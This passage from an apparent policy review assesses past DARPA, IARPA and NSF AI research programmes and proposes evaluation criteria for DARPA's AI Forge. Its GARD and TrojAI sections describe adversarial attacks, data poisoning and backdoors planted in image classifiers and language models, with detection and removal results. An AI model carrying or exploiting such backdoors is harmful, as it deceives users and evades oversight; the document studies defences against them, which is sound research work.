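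*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for XAI, had already proposed a better standard. After a successful explanation, a user can correctly predict what the AI will do, including when it will be wrong. Radiologists in one XAI study partly met this standard, predicting an algorithm's decisions about collapsed lungs better than they identified the condition itself. Turek's slides also report that a method for checking whether a classifier bases its decision on the right evidence raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains in accuracy don't show that anyone understood the classifier better.

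There is little evidence that the programme's work was used. The teams left a public software toolkit. In May 2022 the Pentagon's operational test office published a profile of the programme, DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), which shows interest but not adoption. The best example of use comes from another research programme. Turek reported that a person with an XAI tool was better at finding hidden backdoors in image classifiers than the automated detectors available in September 2020.

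Saliency maps for pictures are of limited help with a language model that writes a page of text. The experience of testing explanations on people carries over best to today's models, and AI Forge will need it if it pays for automatic explanations.

### GARD

Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) was DARPA's programme on attacks that fool AI systems, such as a sticker that makes a classifier mistake a tank for a school bus. Intel (2020) announced in April that it would lead one team with Georgia Tech, in a four-year effort worth several million dollars. The Pentagon asked for $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

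DARPA's official page, *GARD*, sets out the ambitious goal of developing a theory of why machine learning is vulnerable and defences that work against broad categories of attack instead of one attack at a time. Researchers tested their defences on a shared platform called Armory. According to DARPA (2021), they could alter the scenario to check that a defence held up across a range of attacks.

GARD's public outputs are easy to find. They include Armory; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which is a library of attacks and defences; a set of images for studying physical patches that fool object detectors; and sample defences on which researchers can practise evaluation. GARD's own contribution is harder to work out because the toolbox began outside the programme, as a way for academics to share code, and GARD paid to improve it. Crediting GARD with every use of the toolbox would overstate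 its contribution, so the useful figure is how many people use the parts that GARD added.

In March 2024 Turek told an audience that DARPA had given some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which can adapt them for military users. The office was a sensible recipient, but DARPA doesn't state on its page how many people have used the tools since. Someone should ask the office how many systems it has tested with them and whether any result delayed or changed a purchase.

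GARD's theoretical goal remains unmet, since common machine learning methods still lack the kind of security proofs that good ciphers have, according to NIST's 2025 guide to attacks. The tools still suit drones and other systems that classify images, but they cover less of the threat to language models. DARPA's list of the threats that the toolbox addressed in 2021 includes evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference (working out private facts about the training data), but not prompt injection, which became a leading concern only after GARD had started.

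### TrojAI

IARPA's TrojAI programme left the fullest record of the four. It aimed to detect whether someone had planted a backdoor, or trojan, in a finished model. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started work in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to include removing backdoors. The main account is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The programme's managers, its testers and the teams it paid helped write the report, so it isn't an independent review, but it openly describes what didn't work.

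The test design is worth copying. NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors. Teams received some of these models to develop their detectors, then sent their software to NIST, which ran it offline on models the teams had not seen. The teams could not study these hidden models or fix their software during the test.

NIST also kept a reserve set of models to check whether teams had learned about the hidden test by entering it repeatedly. In a 2021 round on image classifiers, the testers looked closely at several teams, whose detectors often did better on the training models than on the hidden ones, a sign of overfitting. But the detectors did no better on the main hidden set than on the reserve set, so the teams had apparently not learned about the test from repeated entries.

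Detectors that reconstructed the trigger were arguably the most successful. Those that looked for odd statistics in a model's weights were faster but got worse as models grew. Techniques for images usually needed a lot of work before they could handle text. Nobody found a way to remove a backdoor and be sure it was gone.

TrojAI scored attempts at removal with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (S₁ − S₂)/S₁ × A₂/A₁

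- S₁ and S₂ are the attack's success rates before and after the repair.
- A₁ and A₂ are the model's accuracy on normal inputs before and after it.

If a repair cuts the attack's success from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 95% to 90%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.947, or about 0.76. The measure rightly penalises repairs that ruin the model, but a repair that scores highly can still leave a usable backdoor. One method scored 0.97 on image classifiers, but the attack still worked on 7% of inputs that contained the trigger. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 77% chance of at least one success.

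The language model round of April 2024 shows even more clearly how a team can solve a benchmark without solving the problem. The best detectors of four teams reached a perfect score, which means that they rated every poisoned model as more suspicious than every clean one. There were only 12 models in the hidden test, and each backdoor in them worked more than 95% of the time. The testers then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Results varied a great deal, and in the worst case a detector did little better than guessing. (In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had made only a small difference, so nobody could have assumed the result either way.)

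The programme also fell behind developments in AI. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in the same month that IARPA announced TrojAI, whose first rounds dealt with image classifiers. The first round on large language models came 14 months after Meta released LLaMA, the open model that made the round possible. By the end, only 194 of the programme's 19,264 models (1%) were large language models, though they took up a quarter of the storage. Reese and colleagues conclude that such models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

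Some of the work still applies. The testers trained simple probes on backdoors in 40 language models, and the probes scored 0.935 on average, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But training the probes requires examples of the trigger, so they are more useful for studying backdoors than for finding them.

The programme also produced a good test of explanations. In a competition, one of its groups turned reconstructed triggers into pictures, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. The clownfish was identified by 92% of them, but wood grain by only 5% and an apple by 3%. Guessing would have given 12.5%, so the last two pictures misled people. Asking people how satisfied they were with the explanations might never have revealed this.

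### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

This programme's partners were NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. NSF published the call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), in February 2023, with deadlines that May and the following January. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a forum post from the time, says that the planned total was $20 million and that the negotiations took a year. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. The first round awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, or about $1 million each.

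The programme aimed to design systems whose safety is "ensured with high levels of confidence", in NSF's words, but NSF set no common test for this demanding standard. Researchers chose their own problems. For example, two University of Pennsylvania professors are linking the design of a system before release to the way it adapts afterwards, according to the GRASP Laboratory. Several of the projects that ExecutiveGov described use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

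No final report or retrospective had turned up by early December 2026. Grants of this kind often run for three years or more, and theory takes longer to spread, so this is not evidence of failure. But an outsider can't yet tell whether the money produced a breakthrough or only papers. NSF could still find out fairly cheaply by asking each of the 11 teams for one claim that others can test on a current model. At $50,000 a test, this would cost $550,000, or about 5% of the first round. The tests would also show whether the work on reinforcement learning applies to language models, which companies now train partly with rewards. It would be unfair to stop funding a team because its claim failed, since nobody told the applicants in 2023 that they would face such a test.

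### Early signs of failure

By the time a final report comes out, the money is gone. Each of the common failures usually shows up earlier, if someone looks for it:

| What goes wrong | Early sign | Cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| A team solves the benchmark but not the problem | Several teams get nearly perfect scores soon after the test opens | Change one condition, such as the strength of the attack, and run the same software again |
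| The method doesn't carry over to larger models | Results get worse, or costs rise steeply, from small models to medium ones | Require results at three or more model sizes |
| No tester adopts the result | Halfway through, nobody outside the team has run the code | Have a stranger install and run it in a day |
| Events overtake the goal | The newest model in the team's results is two years old | Ask a buyer whether anyone would still choose the systems in the test |

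Checking how results change with model size can show years ahead that a method may fail on larger models. Suppose a detector misses 5% of backdoors in models with 100 million parameters, 10% with 1 billion and 20% with 10 billion. If the miss rate keeps doubling with each tenfold increase in size, the detector will miss 40% at 100 billion parameters, and many models in use are larger than that. If the team has a reason to think the trend will stop, it should state that reason before the next test.

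None of these signs justifies cancelling a project on its own. Researchers may learn something about large models from a method that fails on them, and a two-year-old model may be the only one with public training data. But a manager who sees the same sign at two reviews in a row, with no change of plan in between, should stop funding that line of work.

Managers can also hide a failure, even from themselves, by changing the goal. XAI dropped its common tests. It was also meant to produce a computational model of how people understand explanations, but produced descriptive ones instead. TrojAI changed how it scored detectors. There were good reasons for all these changes, but an agency should still keep the original targets on record and report results against them, with the reason for each change.

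### What AI Forge could show in two years

DARPA bases AI Forge on the hypothesis that early-stage research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. Adoption is a poor measure of success here. It is rising anyway, and an agency may adopt a tool because the White House told it to. Other aims in DARPA's guide are easier to check:

| Stated aim | Can a reviewer check it within two years? |
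|---|---|
| Give universities access to large-scale computing and models | Yes, by recording what each team received and when |
| Build shared tools and credible benchmarks | Yes, if outsiders test them |
| Exchange people between universities, companies and government | Partly, by counting moves and asking what prompted them |
| Agree on common standards | Probably not, because standards take longer |
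| Lead companies to invest in these problems | Partly, if companies disclose their plans at the start |
| Make AI more reliable, understandable and secure | For individual methods, but not for AI in general |

A reviewer won't have many projects to judge. If a new group of projects starts every six months and each lasts a year, three groups will finish within two years of the first awards. On the earlier rough guess of six to ten awards a year, that makes nine to 15 projects. DARPA could adopt three criteria for them now, before it knows the results:

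1. **Results on new models.** At least a third of the finished projects produce a method that beats the best simple alternative on hidden cases, using a model released after the team handed in its software.
2. **Use by outsiders.** At least three organisations outside the funded teams have each used a method from the programme in two or more evaluations without the team's help, and can name a decision that it changed.
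3. **Fewer missed failures.** In a randomised trial, testers with the programme's methods find at least 30% more planted serious failures than testers with the same time and budget who don't have them.

Requiring a test on a newer model makes it hard to pass by tuning a method to one benchmark, and reveals methods that are already out of date. The method must also be compared with a serious alternative, such as a careful person reading the logs or another language model judging them. If a team's tool finds the cause of 80% of failures and a plain language model finds 78%, the project has added very little.

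A trial of moderate size could be enough. Suppose each group of testers looks for 100 planted failures, and the usual methods find 50 while the new ones find 65. The gain is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 28.5, so the new methods probably help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Planted failures stand in for real ones, which are too rare to count in two years, so the organisers should base them on real incidents as far as possible.

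DARPA also needs an evaluator with no stake in the outcome to run hidden tests. NIST did this for TrojAI and could do it again on its AITE testbed, although it would have to build new tests. NIST isn't completely independent, because CAISI has a part in AI Forge, but it would still be a better judge than a council that may include the companies whose models are under study.

The thresholds are a matter of judgement. Someone could reasonably ask for a quarter of projects instead of a third, or two outside users instead of three. The exact thresholds matter less than DARPA publishing them before the first demonstrations.

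### Whether strict metrics make research timid

Many scientists dislike targets of this kind, with some reason, because they can discourage risky but valuable research. Suppose a team can choose between a safe project with an 80% chance of a result worth 1 and a risky one with a 10% chance of a result worth 20. On average the safe project yields 0.8 and the risky one 2. But a professor whose next grant depends on passing the test will choose the safe project, and a manager who reports the pass rate to Congress will welcome that choice. One-year awards make this worse, since a team has no time to recover from a bad start.

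TrojAI gives this objection some support. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were extremely sensitive to details such as how long the tested model had trained. They took this as a sign that teams had worked hard to tune their software for each round. That effort could have gone into understanding backdoors.

Managers of milestone-driven programmes can reply that a target sets the goal but leaves researchers free to choose their methods. Turek describes DARPA's job as looking "over the horizon for transformative capabilities", and the agency can fund long shots partly because it stops the ones that aren't working. Without a test, a programme may keep funding respectable work that nobody uses. TrojAI's record also gives the managers some support, because once a team had beaten the target score for a round, it tended to try more experimental techniques, which often did worse. A target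 that a team can meet and then move past may do less harm than a continuous ranking. But the critics would also predict this pattern, since teams experimented only after they had met the target.

The managers are more convincing about the programme as a whole, and the scientists about individual projects. An agency that funds ten of the risky projects described above has a 65% chance of at least one success, and it can set a strict standard for success without requiring every team to meet it. A team whose method failed the hidden test should be eligible for another award if it can explain the failure and its explanation correctly predicts the results on another model.

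Managers should also worry if the pass rate is too high. If 12 of AI Forge's first 15 projects met the criterion on new models, the council might have chosen extraordinarily well, or the simple alternatives might have been too weak. More likely, the projects would have been so low-risk that a company could have done them.
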